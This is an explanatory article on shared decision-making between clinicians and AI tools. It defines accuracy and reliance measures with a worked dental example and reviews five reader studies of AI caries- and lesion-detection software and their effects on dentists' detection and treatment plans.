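# How clinicians and dentists share decisions with AI tools

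## What does it mean for a clinician and an AI tool to share a decision?

Dentists, radiologists, physicians and nurses increasingly see output from AI software when they make decisions. AI advice is the general name for any output meant to inform a clinician's decision, such as a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis. In most of these uses the clinician still makes the final decision. Its quality depends on how accurate the clinician and the software each are alone, and on whether the clinician follows the software on the right occasions.

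Suppose a dentist is looking at a bitewing, an X-ray of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth used to find decay between neighboring teeth. Software has outlined a dark patch on one molar as a possible cavity. If the tooth is decayed, the dentist can accept the outline and treat the cavity, or dismiss it as a shadow and let the decay grow. If the tooth is sound, the dentist can dismiss the outline, which does no harm, or accept it and perhaps drill a healthy tooth. These four outcomes leave out what the dentist would have thought without the outline, which matters a great deal for judging whether the software helped.

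### The main arrangements

In the dentist's case, the outline is on the image from the start. Colonoscopy software works similarly, marking possible growths on the live video while the doctor steers the instrument. The doctor may well form an independent opinion, but nobody records it.

Other systems show their advice only after the clinician has committed to an answer, which the clinician can then revise. Researchers favour this order because it records what the person thought first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. In 20, people made a first judgement before seeing the advice, and in four they saw the advice straight away (some experiments did both).

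Software can also sort cases before a clinician looks at any of them. A breast-screening programme might have software score every mammogram and send the low-scoring ones to one radiologist instead of two. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists, the reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Software can even settle a case alone. Sánchez describes an eye-screening system for people with diabetes that works without a specialist reviewing its results. A rule that leaves some cases to the software and passes the rest to a clinician is called a deferral rule.

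In a fourth arrangement, the AI tool runs in the background. A hospital's sepsis model, for instance, estimates a patient's risk from data in the medical record and raises an alert when the estimate is high. The clinician may already have decided that nothing is wrong, in which case the alert is a reason to reconsider. A nurse who sees no alert may also take that as reassurance.

Finally, the clinician can consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases with access to GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI. The physician chooses when to ask and what to type, so the answer can't reflect a symptom the physician leaves out. The LLM gives an answer with reasons, while the dentist's tool gives an outline.

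In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question on use had at least one named AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who weren't sure what their practice offered.) Much of that use is paperwork. Only 17% had AI that assists with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care. The association did not check these self-reports against what the practices had installed.

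### Measuring accuracy

To score anyone, researchers need a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. It may be the consensus of an expert panel or a more exact scan. If the panel is wrong about a tooth, a dentist who reads that tooth correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose a dentist reads bitewings showing 200 tooth surfaces, first alone and then with the software's outlines. By the reference standard, 40 surfaces are decayed and 160 are sound. The counts in this table are invented.

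| Dentist's first judgement | Software | Decayed surfaces | Of these, dentist finally calls decayed | Sound surfaces | Of these, dentist finally calls decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Outline | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | No outline | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| No decay | Outline | 12 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| No decay | No outline | 4 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **32** | **160** | **12** |

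Sensitivity is the share of decayed surfaces that a reader calls decayed. The dentist alone finds 24 of the 40, or 60%, and the software outlines 32, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound surfaces that a reader calls sound. The dentist alone correctly calls 152 of the 160 sound, or 95%, and the software 144, or 90%.

Neither is better on these numbers, since each gets 176 of the 200 surfaces right. The software calls decay more readily, so it catches more cavities and raises more false alarms. The combination of sensitivity and specificity at which a reader or tool works is called its operating point. A manufacturer can move the software's operating point by lowering the score at which an outline appears. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, but it doesn't make the software better at telling decayed teeth from sound ones. A claim that a tool "finds more disease" therefore means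 little without the number of false alarms.

The patient, by contrast, wants to know how likely a cavity is, given this outline. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. It is 67% (32 of 48) for the software and 75% (24 of 32) for the dentist's first judgements.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of mammography with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same as the invented dental software, in women of whom 1% have breast cancer. Among 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 positive results are therefore correct, a little over 7%. The dental software has a much higher positive predictive value only because a fifth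 of the surfaces in the example are decayed. Von Felten and colleagues note that physicians get this wrong too, and sometimes give the sensitivity when asked for the positive predictive value.

### Measuring reliance

Accuracy measures how often the final decision was right. To work out how the advice affected that decision, we need to know, for each case, the clinician's first judgement, the advice, and the final decision.

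Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong. In the strict sense, the clinician starts out right, gets wrong advice and switches to it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right: the clinician starts out wrong, gets right advice and stays put. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built the two standard measures from these cases and their happier counterparts:

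- Relative AI reliance = cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the clinician switches, divided by all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the clinician stays, divided by all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice.

In the table, the dentist is wrong at first and the software is right on 16 surfaces. Twelve are decayed surfaces that the dentist missed and the software outlined, and the dentist switches to the software's answer on 9 of them. The other 4 are sound surfaces that the dentist judged decayed and the software left unmarked, and the dentist switches on 3. Relative AI reliance is the share of these 16 surfaces on which the dentist switches, which is 12 out of 16, or 75%.

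The dentist is right at first on another 16 surfaces but then gets wrong advice. The dentist keeps the correct answer on 3 of the 4 decayed surfaces that the software missed, but on only 5 of the 12 sound surfaces that it outlined. Relative self-reliance is 8 out of 16, or 50%.

The advice has thus corrected 12 errors and caused 8, and the dentist ends with 180 surfaces right, four more than either the dentist or the software alone. When the two together do better than either alone, the result is called complementarity. Relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance would be close to useless here without the other. A dentist who followed every outline would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and a dentist who switched the software off would score the reverse.

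Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict. Participants who saw only the verdict switched their answer in just 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right, and kept their answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and the advice was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore the more common failure in that group, although judging hotel reviews is very different from reading X-rays.

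Many studies report simpler figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports two of them alongside the relative measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Our invented dentist has an agreement fraction of 94% (188 of 200) and a switch fraction of 62.5% (20 of 32). A colleague who also switches 20 times, but on all 16 surfaces where switching helps and only 4 where it introduces an error, gets 188 surfaces right. A third dentist, who switches on 4 surfaces where it helps and all 16 where it introduces an error, gets 164 right, yet all three dentists have the same agreement and switch fractions.

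Agreement also doesn't show whether the dentist relied on the software. Of the 188 matching decisions, 168 concern surfaces on which the dentist and the software agreed from the start. The dentist may have relied on the outline or ignored it, and the record would be the same either way. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of both measures for that reason.

Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments took the older approach, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. By that count, the dentist follows wrong advice on 16 of 24 surfaces (67%), but on 8 of those 16 the dentist had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. An experiment that shows the advice from the start records no first judgement, so it can't identify such cases individually, and its "over-reliance" may include errors that clinicians would have made anyway.

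Asking people how much they trust the software doesn't solve this either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would only have predicted how often they followed advice, whether it was good or bad. In the hotel-review experiment, relative AI reliance was 39% in the group that also saw which words had driven the classifier's verdict and 30% in the group that didn't, but average trust was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale in both.

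The relative measures have weaknesses too. They use only the disagreements, which were 32 of the 200 surfaces in the example, so one more switch moves either figure by six percentage points. They also leave out cases where the clinician and the software are both wrong in different ways, which can easily happen when a physician and an LLM each propose a diagnosis.

Judging a clinician's reliance on AI also requires asking what the clinician could have known. If wrong outlines look exactly like right ones, the best policy, as Schemmer and colleagues accept, is to side every time with whichever party is right more often. If that is the software, the dentist will "over-rely" whenever it errs, without having reasoned badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines reliance as the probability of following the advice. It then compares people with a rational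 decision-maker who faces the same task, and measures separately the loss from following advice too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A dentist who follows too often may need a warning, but one who can't tell good outlines from bad needs better information, because a warning would only make that dentist ignore more of both.

### Where the ideas come from

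These concepts are older than medical AI and come largely from the study of cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance on it) from disuse (neglect of it). They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. As in the mammography example, when the condition is rare, many of the alarms are false, and people stop responding to them.

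Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to engage it. They wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do.

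Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues. The bias can produce errors of omission, as when a dentist overlooks decay because the AI tool did not outline it, and errors of commission, as when a dentist drills a sound tooth because the tool marked it as decayed. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aided students had a much lower response rate than those who had only their instruments.

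Students in a simulator have less expertise than airline captains, but expertise seems to offer limited protection against automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports the bias in both novices and experts and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance, so the two terms shouldn't be used interchangeably. A dentist who carefully checks an AI tool's outline and is persuaded by it has still over-relied on the tool if the tooth is sound.

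### What a reader study can show about care

Much of the evidence on imaging comes from reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same stored cases with and without AI, outside those patients' care. This design lets researchers compare each clinician's performance under both conditions against a reference standard they already have. They can also plant wrong advice to see who follows it, which would be unethical with a patient waiting for treatment.

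But planting errors makes the advice worse than it would be in use. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time overall, while Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study. However, it makes participants' overall accuracy with the advice weak evidence of their accuracy in ordinary use, where they would see fewer errors and might become less watchful. Reader studies of disease often similarly include a higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, so their positive predictive value will not carry over to the clinic.

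The task in a reading experiment is also narrower than in practice. A reader says whether a surface is decayed, while a dentist must decide whether to drill, wait or take another image, often knowing the patient's history and running behind schedule. Sánchez grades simulated reading experiments as "signals", good for generating hypotheses, and reserves "demonstrated" for findings from randomized or prospective studies with a proper comparison. This is one reviewer's scheme, but the ordering seems right. Even the trials he grades highest mostly don't measure health outcomes. The colonoscopy trials counted growths found, not deaths from bowel cancer, and MASAI tracked cancers that surfaced between screening rounds but not deaths from breast cancer.

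In 20 of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers. Clinicians have years of training to draw on when a suggestion is wrong, and they are accountable to their patients, so researchers need to check the percentages from those experiments in clinicians before applying them to dental surgeries or hospital wards.

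## What changes when AI marks a dentist's X-rays?

Dentists overlook much of the early decay on bitewing X-rays, and two dentists reading the same image often disagree. Several companies therefore sell software that marks suspicious places on the X-ray. In five controlled studies published between 2021 and 2026, dentists read stored X-rays with and without such marks. In three, they found more decay with the software. In the other two, they mainly raised fewer false alarms with the software, and some of the more experienced readers found less disease than they did without it.

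Tooth decay starts in the enamel, the hard outer layer, and works inwards to the dentin. While a lesion (a patch of damage) is still confined to the enamel, a dentist can often halt it with fluoride and advice on diet and cleaning. A deep lesion in the dentin needs a filling. Enamel lesions between the teeth are the faintest on an X-ray. Software that finds more of them could spare patients fillings later, provided dentists don't drill these early lesions as soon as they are found.

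### More decay found

In *The ADEPT study*, Devlin, Williams and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 23 dentists into two groups and gave both the same 24 bitewing X-rays. For one group, a program called AssistDent had already placed an arrow at each suspected enamel lesion between the teeth. These dentists could delete, move or add arrows before saving the image. The other group used the same screen without the program's arrows.

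The 11 dentists without the software found 44.3% of the enamel lesions, and the 12 with it found 75.8%. Specificity fell from 96.3% to 85.4%. The paper reports these as relative changes: a 71% increase in sensitivity and an 11% decrease in specificity. In absolute numbers, dentists with the software found an average of 20 more lesions (49 versus 29) but wrongly marked 26 more sound surfaces (35 versus 9). False alarms rose by more than lesions found because the images contained 241 sound surfaces and only 65 enamel lesions.

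Using AI would bring more false alarms for each extra lesion found where decay is rarer than in the study by Devlin and colleagues, who picked nearly all their images to contain at least one enamel lesion. Suppose 5% of tooth surfaces have one. In 1,000 surfaces, a dentist with the unaided group's accuracy would find 22 of the 50 lesions and raise 35 false alarms. A dentist with the aided group's accuracy would find 38 lesions and raise 139 false alarms. Devlin and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because guidelines tell dentists not to fill enamel lesions, so a patient with a false alarm would only get some unneeded preventive care.

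The study's reference standard probably makes the software look more helpful than it is. At least three specialists marked each image independently, and a lesion counted as real if any one of them had marked it. This rule adds faint and doubtful lesions that unaided dentists can miss. The developers had also trained the software on other images that the same panel labelled under the same rule, so its arrows would tend to match the panel's judgments. Some of the gain may therefore be closer agreement with these specialists about what to call a lesion. Three of the four authors were directors or staff of Manchester Imaging, the company that makes AssistDent.

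Devlin and colleagues compared separate groups of dentists, so one group could have contained better dentists. A 31-point gap is hard to explain this way, since dentists within each group typically differed from their average by about 10 points. A trial led by Sarah Mertens at the Charité hospital in Berlin avoided the problem with a crossover design, in which each dentist worked both with and without the software. Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists’ gaze during caries detection*. Each of 22 dentists read 20 bitewings from a pool of 140. For each image, the dentist drew a slip of paper to decide whether the software, dentalXrai Pro, would be available. The dentist always viewed the plain image first and, if the slip allowed it, could then switch colored overlays on and off. Five experts set the reference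 standard.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a systematic review by Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues (2026), reports that average sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with the software, while specificity did not change significantly. The gain came from enamel lesions. The trial showed no improvement for lesions that had reached the dentin, which are easier to see.

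The Berlin dentists also said how they would treat each lesion, and the software made them more likely to choose drilling. DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* (2021), a trade-press report, gives the figures. For enamel lesions, invasive treatment such as a filling rose from 17% to 24% of decisions, and non-invasive treatment such as fluoride varnish rose from 32% to 36%. For early dentin lesions, invasive treatment rose from 55% to 66%.

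Some of the rise for enamel lesions may simply reflect better detection, because a dentist who misses a lesion doesn't treat it. That explanation works less well for early dentin lesions, where the dentists did not clearly find more with the software but still proposed more fillings. The overlay may have made them surer of a lesion they had already seen, or made it look bigger. Either way, these figures weaken Devlin and colleagues' case for tolerating false alarms. It assumes that dentists leave enamel lesions undrilled, and the Berlin dentists proposed to drill some of them even without the software. (The trial's cost-effectiveness analysis, by Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, projected similar costs and tooth survival with and without it.)

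The third study in which dentists found more decay with AI is also the largest. In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 12 Chinese dentists with at most three years' experience read 402 panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one wide image, from three hospitals. Each dentist read the full set twice, four weeks apart, once with the software and once without it, in random order. They looked only for decay that had spread past the enamel.

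With the software, the dentists' sensitivity to decay rose from 67.4% to 82.4%, while specificity stayed at about 97%. All 12 dentists found more decay, though the gain ranged from 5 to 37 percentage points. Agreement between pairs of dentists also improved.

These results are better than those from Manchester, where detecting more lesions also meant more false alarms. But false alarms still outnumbered correct calls, because only 4% of the teeth were decayed. The positive predictive value was 42% without the software and 48% with it. Counted by patient, specificity was about 60% with and without the software, so the dentists reported decay in about four in ten patients who had none by the reference standard.

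Three experienced dentists set that standard by marking the same panoramic images, without bitewings or an examination of the patients' mouths. Nobody in the study could find a lesion that doesn't show on a panoramic X-ray, or be marked down for missing it. Wu and colleagues had developed the software themselves. Their paper lists DeepCare Inc., a Beijing company, among the authors' affiliations but declares no conflicts of interest. The readings took place in early 2022, so the software is several years older than the publication date suggests.

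### Fewer false alarms

*Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) checked dentists' readings of X-rays against more exact three-dimensional scans, which are a stronger reference standard than a panel looking at the same X-rays. Periapical radiolucencies are dark areas around the tip of a tooth's root, which may be a sign of inflammation that needs root-canal treatment. Thirty dentists in Germany and Turkey looked for them on 50 panoramic X-rays. The same patients had also had a three-dimensional scan within a week, and two experts used the scans to identify 106 affected teeth out of 1,251.

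The X-rays came in ten blocks of five. For each block, a random draw decided whether the dentist would use dentalXrai Pro (version 3.0.9), so each dentist read about half of the X-rays with the software. With it, the share of healthy teeth that dentists wrongly called diseased fell from 4.3% to 2.0%, and positive predictive value rose from 49% to 69%. Sensitivity barely changed, at 46.0% without the software and 45.8% with it. Some of the lesions may be invisible on a panoramic X-ray, in which case marking the image could have helped dentists find them only by luck.

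Although the average was flat, sensitivity rose from 44.0% to 49.1% among the 17 dentists with up to ten years' experience and fell from 50.8% to 41.4% among the seven with more than 15. False alarms fell in both groups. Seven dentists are too few to say much about senior dentists in general. Each dentist also saw any given X-ray only once, so each dentist's aided and unaided figures come from different images.

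Pul and colleagues write that the software made treatment decisions more conservative, the opposite of the Berlin result. Dentists recommended invasive treatment in 26.8% of cases with the software and 29.0% without it, and chose to wait in 23.0% with it and 20.7% without it. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.265, or 0.062 in a model that allowed for differences between dentists, X-rays and teeth). Fewer positive findings would plausibly lead to less treatment, but the trial is weak evidence that they did. Its senior author, Falk Schwendicke, co-founded the company behind dentalXrai Pro and co-wrote the Berlin trial's eye-tracking and cost-effectiveness papers. Pul and colleagues state that their work was independent of the company.

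A team in Amsterdam with no declared interest in the product then tested another version of it, 3.0.12.3, on bitewings. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) recruited six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists. Each judged the same 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with the software's marks. They staged each surface, from sound to deep dentin decay, and said how sure they were. Three other dental radiologists had agreed on the correct answers, finding decay on 152 of the surfaces, mostly in the enamel.

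The students' staging moved significantly closer to the panel's answers (p = 0.039). But the team ran four tests, one for each group and one for all the readers together, and a single p-value just under 0.05 among four tests is weak evidence. The overall change was not significant for the general dentists or the radiologists. This doesn't establish that the software left them unaffected, because the team calculated that with so few readers it had only a 40% chance of detecting the effect in general dentists and a 70% chance in radiologists.

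With the software, sensitivity fell from 78% to 70% among radiologists and from 72% to 64% among general dentists, but hardly changed among students (59% to 60%). Specificity rose in every group. The average radiologist missed about 12 more lesions with the software than without it, but raised six or seven fewer false alarms. That looks like a poor trade for enamel lesions, where a false alarm should lead to no more than fluoride and advice.

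The software also made readers more confident, including when they were wrong. Among students and general dentists, confidence in wrong answers rose closer to confidence in right ones. Doubt normally gives a dentist some warning of a mistake and can prompt a second look or another X-ray. The Amsterdam readers had less of that warning with the software, although the radiologists' confidence still distinguished their right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

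All these comparisons share a weakness that the Chinese study avoided. Every reader in Amsterdam worked first without the software and then with it. If people become faster, surer or stricter the second time they do a tedious task, that change would look like an effect of the software. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues sensibly chose this order to keep the marks from influencing the unaided readings. Having half the readers do a second unaided session instead would have shown how much repetition alone changed the results.

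### What dentists do with the marks

The Berlin trial recorded dentists' eye movements as well as their answers, which gives some idea of how they used the AI's marks. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, found that dentists studied the plain image for an average of 44% of the reading time before switching the marks on. They kept them on for about a quarter of the total time. Many apparently used the software to check a reading they had largely finished, though the timing varied widely.

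Checking the software's findings takes time. The median reading lasted 109 seconds with the software and 87 seconds without it (p = 0.07). Much of the extra movement went back and forth between the X-ray and the list of findings at the side of the screen. But in the study by Wu and colleagues, the average time per X-ray fell from 65 to 50 seconds with the software, and the Amsterdam sessions were 12 minutes shorter. The Amsterdam saving could come from practice, since the session with the software always came second. Practice doesn't easily explain the saving in Wu and colleagues' study. A panoramic X-ray shows all the teeth, so the software's marks may save more searching, and the screen layout in the Berlin study may have used up some of the time its dentists saved.

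Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues conclude from the same recordings that dentists looked at the images more efficiently with the software, but their results support this only weakly. They made 27 comparisons of how soon, how often and for how long dentists looked at different kinds of teeth. Only four reached the usual threshold for significance, and we would expect at least one to do so by chance. With the software, dentists looked more often at teeth with fillings (a median of 68 times, against 47 without it), but their task was to find decay. The software colored fillings blue, in larger patches than the red ones for decay, and the researchers suggest that this may have drawn the dentists' eyes.

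With the software available, dentists also looked less often from one tooth to its neighbor and more often to the opposite jaw. The difference was small but could matter, because going tooth by tooth makes a dentist look at places the software has not marked. If the overlays replace part of that search, dentists are more likely to miss the lesions that the software misses. The Berlin dentists still found more lesions overall with the software, so any lesions they missed this way were fewer than the extra ones the marks helped them find.

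### Do readers move towards the software's operating point?

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that readers anchor on the marks, meaning that they take the software's answer as a starting point and don't adjust far enough away from it. This might explain all of these results. A reader's sensitivity and specificity would both move towards the software's. In Amsterdam the software had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 99%, so it rarely marked a sound surface but left almost half of the lesions unmarked. Anchoring on it should make most readers more cautious about reporting decay.

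This table puts the results side by side, in percent.

| Readers | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI | Software alone: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | 44.3 → 75.8 | 96.3 → 85.4 | not reported |
| Berlin trial | 72 → 81 | no significant change | 75 / 83 (an earlier model) |
| Wu and colleagues | 67.4 → 82.4 | 97.2 → 97.4 | 79.2 / 98.4 |
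| Pul and colleagues | 46.0 → 45.8 | 95.7 → 98.0 | 65 / 87 (other images) |
| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues: students | 59 → 60 | 95 → 97 | 55 / 99 |
| The same: general dentists | 72 → 64 | 92 → 97 | 55 / 99 |
| The same: radiologists | 78 → 70 | 91 → 94 | 55 / 99 |

The explanation fits the Amsterdam figures well, which is expected because the team devised it to account for them. Five of the six changes are towards the software, but the students' sensitivity rose by one point when it should have fallen slightly. The paper describes the radiologists as less influenced than the others, but their sensitivity fell by the same eight points as the general dentists'.

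A dentist can be right to change an answer to match the software. Suppose a dentist thinks that a faint patch is twice as likely to be decay as not. The Amsterdam software left 45% of lesions and 99% of sound surfaces unmarked. If it leaves this patch unmarked, the odds of decay should fall from 2 to 1 to about 0.9 to 1, so changing the answer to "sound" is reasonable. However, this calculation assumes that the software misses faint lesions no more often than others. It probably misses the lesions that look faint to a dentist most often, so the missing mark is weaker evidence than it seems. A dentist who treats it as strong evidence will discard real lesions, which is consistent with the loss of 12 lesions per radiologist.

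The Berlin result fits if we make some guesses about the software. *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier model from the same hospital on 141 bitewings. The model had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83%, compared with 36% and 91% for dentists, according to the review *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*. A tool that calls decay more readily than dentists do should raise their sensitivity. But if the trial's version 1.0.4 had similar sensitivity and specificity to the earlier model, it was hardly more sensitive than the trial's dentists, whose sensitivity was 72% alone and 81% with the software. Their sensitivity with the software would then have exceeded the software's own. Version 1.0.4 may also have been better than the earlier model.

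dentalXrai Pro had opposite effects in two studies, and changes to the software may partly explain why. Without it, general dentists in Amsterdam and dentists in Berlin both had a sensitivity of 72% on bitewings. With it, sensitivity fell to 64% in Amsterdam and rose to 81% in Berlin. The product had gone from version 1 to version 3 between the studies, and the manufacturer may have changed its operating point. The images and expert panels also differed, so the version change can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. The software a dentist would buy because of the Berlin trial is also different from the software tested there.

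Wu and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because they measured the software on the same X-rays and reported each dentist's results. The software's sensitivity was 79.2%. With its help, eight of the 12 dentists exceeded that figure and a ninth matched it. One dentist had scored 81.0% unaided and rose to 87.3%, although moving towards the software's figure would have lowered the score. These dentists seem to have kept most of their own findings and added the software's. This approach works well because the software makes few false marks, and being able to look at the unmarked image first may have encouraged it. The dentists with the lowest unaided scores gained the most. Anchoring predicts this, but so does almost any explanation, since they had the most decay left to find.

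Pul and colleagues' trial is the hardest to explain. The software it used, dentalXrai Pro, had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 87% for lesions at the root tip in an earlier dataset. If the software had moved the dentists towards those figures, they would have found more lesions and raised more false alarms. Instead, they found no more lesions with the software than without it, and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The paper doesn't report how accurate the software was on the trial's own X-rays, so we can't check whether the earlier figures apply.

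The software probably marked far fewer healthy teeth in this trial than in the earlier dataset. With a specificity of 87%, it would have wrongly marked 13% of the healthy teeth, about three on each X-ray. The aided dentists wrongly called only 2.0% of healthy teeth diseased, so they would have had to dismiss at least about 85% of the wrong marks. Perhaps they did, but dentists that good at spotting false marks should not have needed the software to halve their own false alarms. The dentists could also switch between a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, and the paper doesn't report which they used.

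The split by experience causes a second difficulty, whatever the software's accuracy was. Junior dentists' sensitivity rose to 49.1%, so if they were moving towards the software, its sensitivity was at least 49.1%. Senior dentists' sensitivity fell to 41.4%, so by the same reasoning the software's was 41.4% or less. The software can't meet both conditions at a single operating point. The two groups may have chosen different modes, which would in effect be different tools. The difference could also be due to chance, because the margins of error around the two aided figures overlap. Pul and colleagues suggest instead that juniors rely on the marks as a safety net, while for seniors the marks sometimes interfere with well-practised pattern recognition. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

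This explanation can't be tested for Devlin and colleagues' study because they report no accuracy figures for AssistDent alone. The design of the screen would make it more plausible, since the software's arrows counted as the dentist's answer unless the dentist removed them. A dentist who pressed "save" at once would have matched the software's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In the Berlin and Chinese studies, dentists had to switch the overlay on, and sensitivity rose with no significant loss of specificity.

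Anchoring on the marks therefore accounts for the losses in Amsterdam, and possibly for the false alarms in Manchester, but it can't describe how all dentists use them, because readers in the Chinese study surpassed the software. Better predictions would require a record of which answers each reader changed after seeing the marks. An eight-point fall in radiologists' sensitivity could mean that they dropped a few correct findings and gained none, or that they dropped many and gained almost as many from the marks. Both would produce the same group average but need different remedies.

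### How certain are the gains?

Chaple Gil and colleagues searched for studies of AI and tooth decay up to June 2026. They found 28, of which 26 tested software alone. Only Devlin and colleagues' study and the Berlin trial compared dentists with and without the software. The reviewers rated the certainty that AI improves dentists' performance as very low, and concluded that neither study establishes a net benefit to patients. One found more false alarms and the other found more invasive treatment.

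The reviewers judged all 28 studies to be at high risk of bias. The most common problem, found in 25 of them, was the statistical analysis. Many treated teeth or surfaces as independent when they were not, or handled missing and unclear results badly. Teeth in one mouth share the same diet, toothbrush and X-ray exposure, so a dentist who reads one correctly is more likely to read the next one correctly too. Counting each as separate evidence makes the margins of error too narrow.

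Devlin and colleagues estimate that sensitivity with AI was 1.71 times sensitivity without it, with a margin of error from 1.56 to 1.87. They based this on 1,495 judgements by 23 dentists, who all looked at the same 65 lesions on 24 images. The paper also compares the dentists' individual averages, which is a sounder test and still gives a clear difference, but it can't show what would have happened with another 24 images.

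The later studies do better on this point. Pul and colleagues and the Amsterdam team both used models that account for teeth from the same X-ray and judgements from the same reader. The Amsterdam model lets readers differ in accuracy but apparently treats the software's effect on accuracy as the same for all of them, which is a strong assumption for groups of six. Wu and colleagues used a method designed for studies with many readers and many cases, which allows for chance variation in both.

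Chaple Gil and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in their review. Of 137,274 records, they removed 130,245 with automatic rules before anyone read a title, and they kept no sample to show how many relevant studies they had discarded, so there may be more than two trials. They also searched too early to include the Amsterdam and Chinese papers, which appeared in September 2026, the same month as the review. Pul and colleagues' trial was outside the review's scope because it concerned root tips, not decay. Of the three, the Chinese study would do most to raise the rating because of its random order and its 402 X-rays, although its dentists were all beginners and their answers were scored against other dentists' opinions of the same images.

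## Do AI findings lead dentists to better treatment or to more treatment?

None of the five dental studies followed patients, so they can't show whether AI marks led to healthier teeth. The closest evidence is the treatment dentists said they would give. They planned more fillings with AI in the Berlin trial, but their plans did not clearly change in Pul and colleagues' trial. Whether more treatment is better depends on the lesion and on what the dentist does about it.

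### From a finding to a filling

A dentist who finds early decay can compare it with the next X-ray, try to halt it with fluoride and advice, or drill it out and fill the hole. Drilling can't be undone. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues report that the three radiologists who set the reference standard in Amsterdam would monitor 87 of the 96 lesions confined to the enamel, do nothing about seven and fill two. The radiologists would also fill 35 of the 52 lesions in the outer dentin and all four deeper ones, for a total of 41 fillings among the 152 lesions they found.

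The effect of extra detections therefore depends on how readily the dentist drills. This table shows the results we would expect for 1,000 tooth surfaces, 100 of them with early decay, at the accuracy of the two groups in Devlin and colleagues' study. The last two rows add an assumption about drilling, which the study didn't measure.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real lesions found (of 100) | 44 | 76 |
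| False alarms (of 900 sound surfaces) | 33 | 131 |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 37% |
| Fillings if the dentist drills 2% of findings | 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Fillings if the dentist drills 20% of findings | 15 (7 in sound surfaces) | 41 (26 in sound surfaces) |

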